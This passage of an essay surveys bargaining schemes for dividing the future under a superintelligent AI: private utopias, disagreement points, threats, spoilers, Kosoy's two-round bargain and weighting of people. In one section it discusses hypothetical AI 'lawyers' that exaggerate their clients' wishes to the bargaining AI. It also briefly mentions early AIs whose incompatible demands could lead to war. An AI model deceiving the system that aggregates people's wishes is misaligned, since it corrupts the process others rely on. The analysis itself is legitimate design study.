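A division of resources needs less agreement, because each party decides what to do with its own share. Work on moral uncertainty has also used this idea. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think a donor who can't decide between two moral theories should split her money in proportion to her confidence in each. Their example is Jane, who should give her fortune to a deworming programme according to one theory and to local soup kitchens according to the other. Plant (2022), in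 *Wheeling and dealing*, divides a morally uncertain person's resources among representatives of each theory, who then bargain with each other.

Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, applies the idea to people, with a separate utopia for each person based on their own extrapolated volition.

Equal shares can be very inefficient if people want different amounts. Suppose A needs only 0.1% of the universe to be completely satisfied, while B values every unit equally.

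| | A's share | A's satisfaction | B's share | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A keeps only what A needs | 0.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Moving from the first row to the second almost doubles what B gets and takes nothing from A. But A has no selfish reason to agree, because A already has everything A wants. Nash's rule doesn't help if the equal split is the disagreement point, because A's gain is then at most zero, and so is the product of the two gains. If both parties start with nothing, Nash's rule picks the second row.

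Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a larger version in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether the future could be nearly as good as possible according to several moral views at once. Most people might want a pleasant, familiar civilisation, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get almost everything they want.

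Such trades become harder if A has even a slight use for the extra resources. Suppose A gets 99 units of satisfaction from the first 0.1% of the universe and 1 more unit spread evenly over the rest. If neither party starts with anything, Nash's rule still gives A only 0.1%. But if the AI starts by dividing the universe equally, A owns half of it and benefits slightly from every part. B could offer only other parts of the universe in exchange for A's surplus, and A values those no more. A therefore keeps half, although it would lose only about half a unit by giving up nearly all of it.

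Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar warning about timing. People who bargain while they are poor may be content with the goods they need most. Once they are very rich, their remaining wishes may grow in step with their resources and take far more to satisfy. A division followed by trade can therefore lead to a different future from a bargain among the same people.

### What private utopias might waste

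Kosoy regards private utopias as a lower bound on what her bargain would achieve, and says the best outcome might be quite different. Private utopias appeal to her partly because they protect people from others' disapproval. She imagines a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and wants to prevent it everywhere. She would rather let things she dislikes happen far away than give others that much control over her life.

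Wei Dai, who also devised the example of the paperclip and staple AIs, was the critic who thought private utopias might waste almost everything of value. Dai's guess was halfway on a logarithmic scale. Suppose paperclips score 1 and the best possible future scores 1 followed by 30 zeros. The halfway point is 1 followed by 15 zeros, which is vastly better than paperclips but only a millionth of a billionth of the best possible score.

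Kosoy had answered that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. She also feared that a utilitarian superintelligence would kill her and everyone she loves, because it could use their atoms to make happier minds. Dai thought this concern was reasonable for some kinds of utilitarianism, but was not proposing to build such an AI. Dai wanted one that would encourage people to reflect on philosophy, or make them better at it.

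Another participant suggested that people might start in private utopias and gradually come to favor a more utilitarian use of the universe. Dai doubted this, because people might ask the AI to make them more moral and partly mean that they wanted fewer doubts about what they already believed.

Kosoy's reply explains why most people might accept private utopias, but it doesn't show that utilitarians would consider the loss small. The size of the loss depends on how much of their shares other people would give up. Suppose 1% of people are utilitarians. If everyone else is content with a thousandth of their own share and gives the utilitarians the rest, the utilitarians end up with about 99.9% of the universe. If everyone else has a use for every galaxy they own, the utilitarians may be left with their original 1%.

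### When trade captures most of the value

Trade works best between people who want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention groups that care about different places, want resources at different times, or accept different levels of risk. People can also share a hybrid good. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise, and each group might get far more of what it values than it could with half the resources alone. Superintelligent AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

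Trade is much less promising between groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though her views are closer to Bob's. Two utilitarians could have the same problem if they disagreed about which experiences are best, since each would think the other was wasting most of a galaxy.

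So much depends on how many people would always want more. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that extreme wealth will shift people's spending towards the wishes that are hardest to satisfy. Some of these wishes may be altruistic, but someone might equally want more copies of themselves or more galaxies to collect.

They find weak evidence about this in how much billionaires give away now. Billionaires together hold about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Being very rich evidently doesn't lead people to spend most of their money on others, although today's billionaires are far poorer than the owner of a galaxy would be.

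Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a rough guess about altruists' starting position. If one person in a hundred has altruistic preferences, they might make up about one in ten of those who always want more. If everyone else sold their surplus in equal amounts to each person who always wants more, the altruists would end up with about a tenth of the universe. That is much more than 1%, but they would still lose about nine tenths of what they wanted, even if they all agreed with one another.

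### When people care about each other's shares

A division works well only if people mostly care about what happens in their own shares. Kosoy accepts that some private utopias might contain people created with low status so that the owner could lord it over them, but owners would not be allowed to simulate anyone already alive without that person's consent. Dai asked why a bargain would lead to that rule if many people wanted to punish copies of one hated person and only that person and a few others objected. Kosoy's second round of bargaining partly answers this, because it starts from a first round that ignores each person's wishes about what others experience.

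Isolation can also fail in less obvious ways. A commenter on *The ELYSIUM Proposal* imagines Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anyone but cares that an ethical AI built his utopia. Bob believes an ethical AI must punish certain people. His wish is about the AI that builds everyone's utopias, so the AI can't satisfy it within Bob's share alone.

Even harmless plans can ruin one another. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, floodwater is entering two mine shafts, one holding 10 giraffes and the other 20 canaries. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it but drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. If two rescuers each get half the bricks and try to block different shafts, the bricks wash in with the water and every animal dies, which both rescuers think is the worst outcome.

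In another of their examples, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which she should help to create happy people and one on which creating people is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two gifts cancel each other out. On both theories, it would be better to buy bed nets that protect children from malaria. The theories' representatives would buy the nets if they made a deal, but neither would do so acting alone.

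But deals between two parties are not always enough. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or use it to make something everyone values.

Suppose the simulations are worth 1 to their owner, and each galaxy used for the common good is worth 0.001 to every person. Nobody has a selfish reason to switch to the common good alone, and two people who agreed to switch together would get only 0.002 each. More than a thousand people would have to switch together for each of them to be better off. If all million switched, each would get 1,000 instead of 1. But anyone who broke the agreement would do slightly better, so it has to be binding. A bargain or a parliament that decides for everyone could set up a binding agreement in one step.

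The freedom to trade also makes threats possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals in her own share unless Bob gives her part of his. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used for something good, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whereas both parties to an ordinary trade can agree that the offer has made nothing worse.

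Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce. Some rules, including one against threats, would therefore have to apply in every share, and the parties would need a way to decide on them together. If they decided by majority vote, the majority could also ban things that it didn't care for but a minority valued highly. If the rules needed everyone's consent, Alice could refuse to give up her threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that any legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

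## What happens if the parties do not agree?

Alice could demand part of Bob's share because he would be worse off if they failed to make a deal. In any bargain, what people will accept depends on the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they don't agree. For human negotiators, existing circumstances usually determine this point. The designers of an AI that bargains on everyone's behalf would have to choose one, and they have at least five candidates.

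### Five fallbacks for the same two people

Suppose Nora and Omar could produce 10 units of wealth with the AI's help and divide them however they like. Each values every unit equally and doesn't care what the other gets. Nora now has 6 units and Omar has 2. Nash's rule then gives each of them their fallback plus half of whatever remains.

| Fallback | Nora, Omar without a deal | Nora, Omar with a deal |
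|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| One of them, drawn by lot, takes everything | 5, 5 on average | 5, 5 |
| Each gets half the resources and works alone | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Both keep what they have now | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Both carry out their threats | 3, −3 | 8, 2 |

Omar's share ranges from 5 to 2, although his wishes and the total stay the same. Death, the lottery and the equal split all lead to the same division here, but only because Nora and Omar want the same thing and are indifferent to each other. The divisions would differ if one party were unusually fond of life or unusually hostile.

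### Death as the alternative

Kosoy uses everyone's death as the disagreement point, so rich and poor people would face the same outcome if bargaining failed. But one group may mind dying more than the other, and under the bargaining rules that difference affects the result.

Suppose Lena values bare survival at 95 and Piet values it at 20. Both value survival with all the spare resources at 100 and death at zero. Because Lena values bare survival so highly, any deal that keeps her alive gives her at least 95% of the most she could gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule therefore gives her only about 6% of the spare resources and Piet the other 94%, while Nash's rule gives her none.

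Someone who doesn't mind the fallback is a worse problem. A few people believe that the best world has no suffering, and therefore no one in it. They would prefer no deal to any future with people in it, so one such person among eight billion could rule out everything except extinction.

Kosoy recognised that some people's wishes might wreck the bargain in this way and suggested filtering out the outliers. A commenter thought such people were almost certain to exist, but saw no principled way to choose whom to remove. If two people's demands are compatible with everyone else's but not with each other, removing either person would save the bargain. The commenter also doubted that these people would be the least thoughtful, since some moral views are so unusual that people mostly reach them by thinking hard.

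### Do gains from coercion count?

If bargaining starts from what people already have, which seems natural, it matters how they got it. Suppose Nora has 6 units because her armed guards force Omar to work for her. If she had left him alone, they would have had 4 each. Both could gain if she dismissed the guards and he worked willingly.

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan starts negotiations from whatever balance people have reached by attacking each other and defending themselves. Omar would then agree to keep working for 3 units instead of 2. Buchanan accepted that such a contract could amount to slavery.

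David Gauthier disagreed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He excludes from the starting position whatever people gained by making others worse off than they would have been without any dealings between them. The exception is harm that people must do to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Nora and Omar would then start from 4 each and end with 5 each.

Gauthier argued that Buchanan's contract wouldn't last. Once the guards were gone, Omar would have no reason to keep paying for an advantage she had only because of them. This is a good argument about human societies, but a powerful AI could enforce the contract forever.

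A different argument for Gauthier's rule still applies. If the AI counts whatever people hold on the day it launches, they have a reason to seize as much as they can beforehand. The rule would remove that incentive.

Gauthier's rule would be very hard to apply to nations. Their wealth comes from centuries of conquest and trade, and the AI would have to estimate what each nation would have had without the conquest. In most of those alternative histories, the people now alive would never have been born. The rule also protects only people others want to cooperate with. If Omar had nothing to offer, Nora would have no reason to bargain with him under Gauthier's theory. The AI's designers could include him anyway, but they would need a moral reason from outside the theory.

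The practical reason to start from present power is that powerful people might otherwise refuse to take part. A fallback that strips them of everything may be fairer, but they could block its use.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In 1953, John Nash extended his theory to cases where the parties choose the disagreement point themselves. Each first commits to a threat. They then bargain, knowing that both will carry out their threats if they fail to agree.

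Suppose Nora threatens to burn the harvest. Burning it would reduce her from 6 to 3 and Omar from 2 to −3. He would lose 5 units to her 3, so the gap between them would widen from 4 to 6. The threat raises her share of the eventual deal from 7 to 8, even though she burns nothing. A threat helps the person who makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes how this works with more people under a related rule, the CoCo value. What each person gets depends on a set of imaginary contests in which everyone splits into two coalitions, and each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Being good at hurting others therefore increases what a group's members get, even if the group never hurts anyone.

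Somebody could miscalculate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early general-purpose AIs might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations, because they could be intelligent in other ways without being good at bargaining. The results could include war between great powers. A single AI that calculated the whole bargain would avoid such clashes, but if it used threats as the disagreement point, it would still reward Nora for being able to burn the harvest.

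Later work has looked for rules that threats can't influence. Under one such rule, the ROSE value from 2022, giving the players buttons that destroy utility doesn't change what anyone gets, even if one player's button is powerful and the other's does nothing.

Under this rule, the ROSE value oddly gives a baker one cent for a loaf he has already baked and can either hand over or throw away. Throwing it away wouldn't benefit him, so refusing to hand it over looks like a threat. If he calls the customer before he starts baking, he can decline to bake without threatening anyone, and he can ask for a price that covers his costs. Telling a threat from an ordinary refusal therefore requires deciding what would have happened otherwise, which is what Gauthier and Buchanan disagreed about.

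The ROSE value can also recommend several outcomes, so the players have to bargain again over the smaller differences between those outcomes. It is still vulnerable to some threats of the form "do this, or else". Its author's first attempt at a stronger rule had the same weakness. The author then described another rule that provably avoids this weakness, but said that much work remained.

### A lottery for the universe

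In January 2010, Wei Dai proposed on the online forum LessWrong that programmers build one AI for each person and give it that person's utility function. At a fixed time, a supervising process would draw one of the AIs at random and let it take over the universe. Until then, the AIs would negotiate, and the supervisor would help them enforce their agreements. If they all agreed on a plan, it wouldn't matter which AI the supervisor drew.

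The scheme's disagreement point, the outcome if the parties do not agree, is a random-dictator baseline, in which one party drawn by lot decides everything. The scheme does not require comparing how strongly different people feel. Dai thought there was little question that it was fair, because everyone would have the same bargaining power.

Dai then found that Yudkowsky had already mentioned a very similar idea and had warned that a delegate might threaten the others by committing to a terrible policy to extract concessions. Dai suggested that each delegate treat any outcome worse than the lottery as only as bad as the lottery, so that threats would give it no reason to concede.

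But this would also make the delegate ignore real disasters. Suppose someone values the lottery at 0, heaven at 1 and hell at −100. A coin toss between heaven and hell is worth −49.5 to them, but their delegate would count hell as 0, value the toss at 0.5, and might agree to it.

The moral parliament has the same baseline without holding a lottery, because Bostrom's delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A group with 1% of the seats therefore negotiates as if it had a 1% chance of ruling the world.

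Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed what could go wrong when delegates stand for people. He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. They are spoilers, meaning that they want what others most want to avoid, and want it for its own sake, not as a tactic.

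The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics would accept too if they feared the maximum punishment enough, so both groups would vote for the lesser punishment. That punishment can be almost arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

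### The arithmetic of spoilers

Yudkowsky restated the problem in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people are spoilers, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would each create heaven, the lottery is worth this much to everyone except the spoilers:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other parties are therefore better off with a future worth nothing to them than with the lottery. The spoilers can demand that the AI use every resource in the universe as they wish, in exchange for doing no harm, and everyone else should accept.

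A reviewer of Cederborg's post asked for a smaller example with five people, cake and spanking. Suppose four people would serve cake to everyone, which is worth 1 to each of the four. The fifth would rather spank the other four, which is worth −5 to each of them. On average, the lottery gives each of the four 0.8 from cake and −1 from spanking, for a total of −0.2, so they would give up all the cake to avoid it.

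In general, if spoilers make up a fraction p of the population, the lottery is worse than nothing for everyone else when hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as heaven is good. This threshold is 4 times if one person in five is a spoiler, 99 times if one in a hundred is, and about 8 billion times if only one person on Earth is. Even the last threshold might be exceeded, because a superintelligent AI would be designing the hell.

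These calculations show the least that people would accept, and a bargaining rule might give them more. To see whether it would, suppose 99 ordinary people and one fanatic have the following invented utilities.

| Outcome | The fanatic | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Best future | 0 | 1 |
| Lesser punishment | 0.5 | −100 |
| Maximum punishment | 1 | −10,000,000 |
| No deal, so a lottery decides who rules | 0.01 | about −99,999 |

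Nash's rule chooses the lesser punishment with certainty. Compared with a coin toss between that punishment and the best future, this roughly doubles the fanatic's gain. It lowers each other person's gain by only about one part in 2,000, which reduces the product of those 99 gains by about 5%. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is slightly worse, since it adds about one chance in 11,000 of the maximum punishment. The difference between 1 and −100 is tiny compared with ten million.

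If the spoilers wanted exactly the opposite of what everyone else wanted, one side could gain only if the other lost. They would have nothing to trade, so the bargain would leave everyone with what the lottery was worth, which is still −0.01 in Yudkowsky's example.

An equal division of resources has a similar weakness. If the value of heaven and the harm of hell both grow in proportion to the resources that go into them, giving the spoilers 1% of the universe for certain is as bad for everyone else as giving them a 1% chance of all of it. A rule could forbid the spoilers to harm anyone already alive, but they could still create new victims whom others care about.

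Rules designed to resist threats may not help either. When Nora threatens to burn the harvest, she is threatening to hurt herself in order to hurt Omar, and a rule can prevent her from gaining by that. The fanatic isn't threatening anyone, because he would punish the heretics even if nobody were watching. Bostrom's condition that delegates must not blackmail one another doesn't cover him, for the same reason.

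Cederborg acknowledges that his example fails if delegates know that the majority always wins. But then any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. He would rather limit which wishes about a person the AI may adopt.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism completely. He wrote on Arbital that it was more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The version Cederborg criticised had been public since 2016. The lottery had looked fair because it gave everyone an equal chance of ruling, even though this did not give everyone an equal ability to do harm.

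### Kosoy's two rounds

If death is the fallback, a spoiler has no chance of ruling, but he may still want to hurt people. Suppose Hal hates Vera. His own comfort is worth 2 to him, and her misery would be worth another 8. Vera values a good life at 10 and a miserable one at 1, which is still better than death. With this fallback, an AI applying Nash's rule would give Vera a 43% chance of misery.

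Kosoy's repair is to bargain twice. In the first round, the AI treats each user as if everyone else's experiences already suited that user perfectly. She calls the step that does this "denosing", because it takes the nosiness out of people's wishes. For user i with utility function u, it is

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

xᵢ is everything that user i experiences, x₋ᵢ is what the other users experience, and y is everything else that people care about but nobody observes directly. The formula keeps xᵢ and y fixed and replaces the other users' experiences with x′, the experiences user i would most like them to have.

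The whole procedure has three steps:

1. The AI finds a bargain using the denosed utilities Dᵢuᵢ, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. Call the result μ₀. It may be a lottery.
2. The AI calculates what μ₀ is worth to each user according to their real wishes. This gives a new disagreement point, d₁ᵢ = E[uᵢ], where E means the average over μ₀.
3. The AI finds a second bargain using the real utilities uᵢ, starting from d₁. The result is the final outcome.

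In the first round, the AI scores Hal as if Vera were already miserable, so he has nothing to gain by making her miserable. The bargain gives him comfort and her a good life. According to their real wishes, this outcome is worth 2 to Hal and 10 to Vera, and these values become their fallbacks. In the second round, any chance of misery would put Vera below 10, so the AI can't impose it. Hal could still offer her something in return for a change he wanted, but she could refuse.

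The first round ignores kindness as well as malice. If Hal were Vera's father and wanted her to be happy, the AI would treat that wish as already satisfied too. The second round counts such wishes, and it starts from a reasonable outcome for everyone, so they can only improve that outcome.

The procedure protects only the experiences of users, the people alive at launch. Minds the AI creates later seem to fall under y, which the first round leaves as it is. Cederborg's fanatics could therefore bargain from the start for the right to torment newly created heretics. Kosoy suggested an "amplified" version for outliers, which would also treat y as if it already suited them. She was willing to apply it to people who would truly prefer extinction to any suffering.

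A commenter asked how the AI would choose who gets the amplified version. The AI can't apply it to everyone, because then nobody's wishes would determine y. If the AI applied it to anyone who seemed too willing to let the bargain fail, it might silence altruists who had good reasons to worry about terrible suffering.

The same commenter raised a harder problem, in which Hal wants to experience Vera's suffering himself, in every detail. His experience would then contain a copy of her. If the AI lets him choose it, the copy's suffering becomes part of the fallback for the second round, and Vera can't stop it unless he agrees. If the AI treats the copy as Vera and gives it what she wants, Hal gets an experience he may hate. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to feel Hitler suffer has to live through Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

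Kosoy hoped that a mathematical theory she was developing would let the AI disregard any wish that depends on running another user's mind, so almost anything could count as satisfying Hal. She admitted that the theory had bigger problems at that stage. The commenter also doubted that it would exclude a wish that identified Vera indirectly, such as a wish for an experience that comes with strong evidence that she is really the one suffering.

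### What if people lie?

All of this assumes that the AI knows what people want. If it has to ask them, they have reasons to lie. One critic of Dai's 2010 scheme gave the example of someone who wants 6 units of something but programs their AI to want 12, then has it settle for 6 in return for a concession on something else.

Kosoy proposed giving each user an AI "lawyer" that would make the best possible case for them. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled negotiators would lose their advantage. But the lawyers would still have a reason to lie to the AI that calculates the bargain.

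A commenter explained that a lawyer could claim its client would rather die than accept certain outcomes, even though the client would be glad to have them. If the AI believes this, it rules those outcomes out, and the client may get something better. But if enough lawyers do this, no outcome remains that everyone seems to prefer to death. Each lawyer would therefore exaggerate until the extra benefit to its client no longer justified the extra risk, and some risk of total failure would remain.

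Suppose there are two lawyers. If both are honest, their clients get 5 each. If only one exaggerates, its client gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both exaggerate, no deal is possible and everyone dies, which is worth 0. In the equilibrium where both lawyers behave alike, each exaggerates 40% of the time, so everyone dies 16% of the time.

A milder fallback makes agreement less likely, as the commenter also pointed out. If failure were worth 2 to each client instead of 0, each lawyer would exaggerate two thirds of the time and the talks would fail 44% of the time. Designers therefore have a reason to choose a frightening fallback if they want people to be honest, but a mild one if they expect some talks to fail.

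Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a satisfactory solution and listed other options. A less powerful AI might help to scan people's brains, so that the main AI could read their wishes directly. Reliable lie detectors might work if they could also catch people who deceive themselves. If there were enough evidence, the AI could learn from how people behaved before they had any reason to mislead it. It could also start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. Economists know many ways to reward honesty, but most of them use money, which may be useless in a bargain over the whole future.

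Extrapolating people would reduce the problem, because the AI would examine their minds instead of taking their word. But another critic of Dai's scheme noted that people could change their own preferences before the AI read them. Their future selves might regret it, but their present selves would have got what they wanted. This resembles Novikov's worry about groups that make themselves care enormously about one issue. Both designs are open to this kind of manipulation, since the AI reads people's wishes after they have had a chance to change them.

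### What the collective design does instead

The collective design has no bargain, but it still needs to deal with disagreement. Arbital proposes that the AI should leave alone anything on which people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. If people agree that they don't want to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should keep them from becoming paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

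The article concludes that if nothing coheres, not even the wish to survive, the programmers have probably defined volition badly. It warns against trying a dozen definitions until one seems to work, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Yudkowsky had already written in 2004 that if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely".

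Arbital also describes a check for cases where most people's wishes agree on something dreadful. The AI first extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets them approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would disregard others' welfare if they had the power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down safely, and people think again or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

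In a bargain, the fallback affects the outcome even when everyone agrees, because the parties know what they would get if they did not agree. Arbital's procedure is meant to prevent this by having the AI remove any concern about the check from the extrapolated people, and any hope of getting something better by rejecting the first result from the contributors. It is unclear whether an AI could delete such thoughts from someone's reasoning without changing the rest of their judgment.

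The design does limit what spoilers can gain. A spoiler with strong feelings can reduce coherence and may stop the AI from doing something good. But he can't win concessions by agreeing to step aside, because there is no bargaining. Unless many others share his wishes, he can at most keep the world as it is.

### Whom inaction favours

Having the AI do nothing works well when people disagree about pizza toppings, because each person can eat a different one. It works less well when they disagree about something they share. If their extrapolated wishes don't cohere on whether machines may enter the villager's valley, the AI does nothing, and whoever owns the land or the machines decides.

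If the machine does nothing, Nora keeps 6 units and Omar keeps 2. This is Buchanan's starting position, without the 2 extra units a deal could have given them. If Nora's guards are forcing Omar to work, and people's wishes don't cohere on whether to stop her, the guards stay. Omar could fairly complain that the machine favored Nora by not freeing him when it could.

An Arbital reader made a similar point in a comment. Suppose someone became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk. They could divide all resources equally among everyone alive or do nothing. The reader thought people could justifiably object to either choice, and saw no simple way to decide which was right.

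Keeping options open also favours some parties over others. Suppose some people want to settle a distant galaxy now, and others want it left untouched until humanity has decided what to do with it. To keep both options available, the AI has to stop the settlers. Waiting favours people who are in no hurry and is worst for those who will die before the decision.

If the AI shuts down, whoever builds the next powerful AI will determine the future. If that next AI is lethal, as Kosoy assumed, the collective design may have the same disagreement point as her bargain, only reached later.

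Arbital partly avoids this by recommending that people first build a more limited AI to escape the immediate danger, and only then attempt CEV with a second AI. The second AI could then shut down without leaving everyone exposed to that danger. But whoever controlled the first AI would have the least reason to mind if the second one failed.

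## How much weight does each person or nation get?

A party's weight is how much its wishes count in the final outcome. In a bargain, someone has to write the weights down before the AI can calculate anything, so people can read them and object. In the collective design, part of each person's weight comes from how much they influence others during the extrapolation. Someone who persuades many people has more effect on the outcome than someone nobody listens to, even if the AI counts everyone's final wishes equally.

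### Weights in Nash's formula

Nash's original rule treats all parties alike. To weight them differently, the AI can raise each party's gain to a power and choose the outcome with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which usually add up to 1. Equal weights give the same outcome as the original formula.

If two people each value every extra unit of a resource as much as the last, each gets their fallback. They then split what is left in proportion to their weights. Nora and Omar, from the earlier example, now have 6 and 2 units and could have 10 between them with the AI's help. Suppose the designers consider weighting them by present wealth, which would give Nora three quarters of the weight and Omar one quarter.

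| Weights | Fallback | Nora, Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Nothing | 5, 5 |
| Equal | What they have now | 7, 3 |
| By present wealth | Nothing | 7.5, 2.5 |
| By present wealth | What they have now | 7.5, 2.5 |

Nora's wealth can help her through the fallback or through the weights. If only the fallback reflects it, she starts with three times as much as Omar and ends with a little over twice as much. If the weights reflect it, she ends with three times as much whatever the fallback is. So people who are told that everyone will have equal weight also need to know the fallback to judge how much they will get.

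A weight can also stand for a number of people. Suppose three people want to spend a shared budget on a telescope, and a fourth wants to spend it on a garden. The telescope's share of the budget appears three times in the Nash product, so the telescope gets three quarters. The split would be the same if only one person wanted the telescope but had three times the weight of the person who wanted the garden.

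The number of people who want something doesn't matter in this way under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The telescope and the garden would each get half the budget, even if a billion people wanted the telescope. If all four people wanted money for themselves instead, both rules would give each of them a quarter. So "one person, one share" can mean very different things, depending on the bargaining rule and on whether people want the same shared thing.

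### Whom to count

The Arbital reader who imagined becoming dictator also doubted that equal weight for every living person was the obvious choice. In a comment on the article, the reader described five imaginary people, each with a different proposal.

| Who proposes it | Rule | A consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Equal weight for every living person | About eight billion equal shares |
| Bob | Equal weight for every creature the AI can plausibly extrapolate | Humans might hold a small minority of the shares |
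| Carol, who is rich | Weight by present influence | Present inequality continues |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Equal weight for every human who has ever lived | Living people hold about 7% |
| Evelyn, who has many children | Weight for people who would have existed in future generations | The result depends on which future the AI assumes |

The 7% figure uses demographers' rough estimate that 117 billion people have ever been born. Evelyn's rule is the hardest to apply, because the AI's choices will determine who is born. If the AI counts the people who would have lived without it, it gives shares to many who will never exist. If it counts the people who will actually live, a party can gain weight by arranging for a future full of people who agree with it.

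The reader didn't expect people to converge naturally on any of these rules. The reader also questioned whether equal weights would prevent conflict over AI. The obvious way to prevent such conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight the project. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people who could most easily stop it.

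They might accept this if the world grew much richer, since even a small share could then leave them better off. The reader agreed that this would satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes would compete for the same resources no matter how plentiful those resources were.

Yudkowsky answered that he doubted his reply would satisfy the reader, and pointed to sections he had added to the article. There he defends counting only the living, partly on the grounds that the dead can't object to being left out. The wishes of dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on superintelligence, would probably not be strange to us. But as with animals, a large majority of extrapolated people could add the dead later.

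This argument would also exclude infants and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, since they can't support or oppose the project. The article includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and because the living will have to inhabit the future that the AI creates. Their relatives might also take offence, and a rule with no exceptions is simpler. The boundary is therefore based on a mixture of fairness, politics and convenience, which makes it unsatisfying as a moral principle. People can still converge on a rule while disagreeing about why it is right.

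The article uses contribution as a weight in only one place, the check that lets the project's contributors reject a dreadful result. It suggests three measures: how much someone achieved, how much they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did as a fraction of what they could have done. These can give very different weights. Suppose a cleaner gives the project $100 out of savings of $1,000, and a billionaire gives $1 million out of $1 billion. The billionaire has 10,000 times the cleaner's weight if we measure the amount given, but the cleaner has 100 times the billionaire's if we measure the fraction of what each could have given.

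### Equal shares or a deal among the powerful

*Moral Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, proposes aligning AI to all sentient beings. In a 2025 discussion of the post, one reader repeated Arbital's political argument for extrapolating only humans, which is that humans hold the power over AI and have to agree on how to use it. Animals would still benefit if those people cared about them.

Another participant replied that a bargain based on who has power would give far too much weight to heads of state and the employees of AI companies. They knew of no case in which bargaining had led to equal weight for everyone in the world. They expected that, if humans keep control of AI, a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, would negotiate and improvise a division.

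The first participant still favoured one vote for each living human, mainly because any reasonable division is much better than a fight over world domination. A complicated scheme gives everyone something to argue about, and while they argue they may race to build the AI first. Equal weights are also easier to check. Anyone who inspects the AI's instructions can see whether each person counts once, but can't easily tell whether a long list of special weights matches what the parties agreed on.

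The participants also disagreed about whether democracy is a useful precedent. The supporter of equal votes thought extending "one person, one vote" to the world would be a relatively small step. Another participant answered that governments had given their citizens power out of self-interest, because people's work was too valuable to waste. If AI does the work, governments may no longer have that reason.

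Much of this disagreement was between a recommendation and a forecast, and both could be right. Equal votes may be the best rule to campaign for even if powerful people will probably choose another. The rule's simplicity helps when everyone would rather agree than fight, but it gives someone who expects to win the fight little reason to accept equal votes.

Weighting by present influence could also preserve today's inequalities for a very long time. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an argument that advanced AI will take over all work, including founding companies. Everyone would then have access to equally good investment advice, so every fortune would grow at about the same rate and the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed. Inequality might grow rapidly just before that, and a bargain that weighted people by their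 wealth at launch would make that inequality part of the agreement.

Forethought's essay on moral public goods gives another reason to spread weight widely, one that doesn't depend on fairness. It tentatively favours a relatively wide distribution of power because this allows more gains from trade. In its example, a million galaxy owners can all gain by funding a common good together. If one person owned every galaxy, nobody else would have anything to contribute.

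### Comparing how strongly people feel

Yudkowsky's coherence rule also gives weight to strength of feeling, so the AI needs an exchange rate between different people's feelings.

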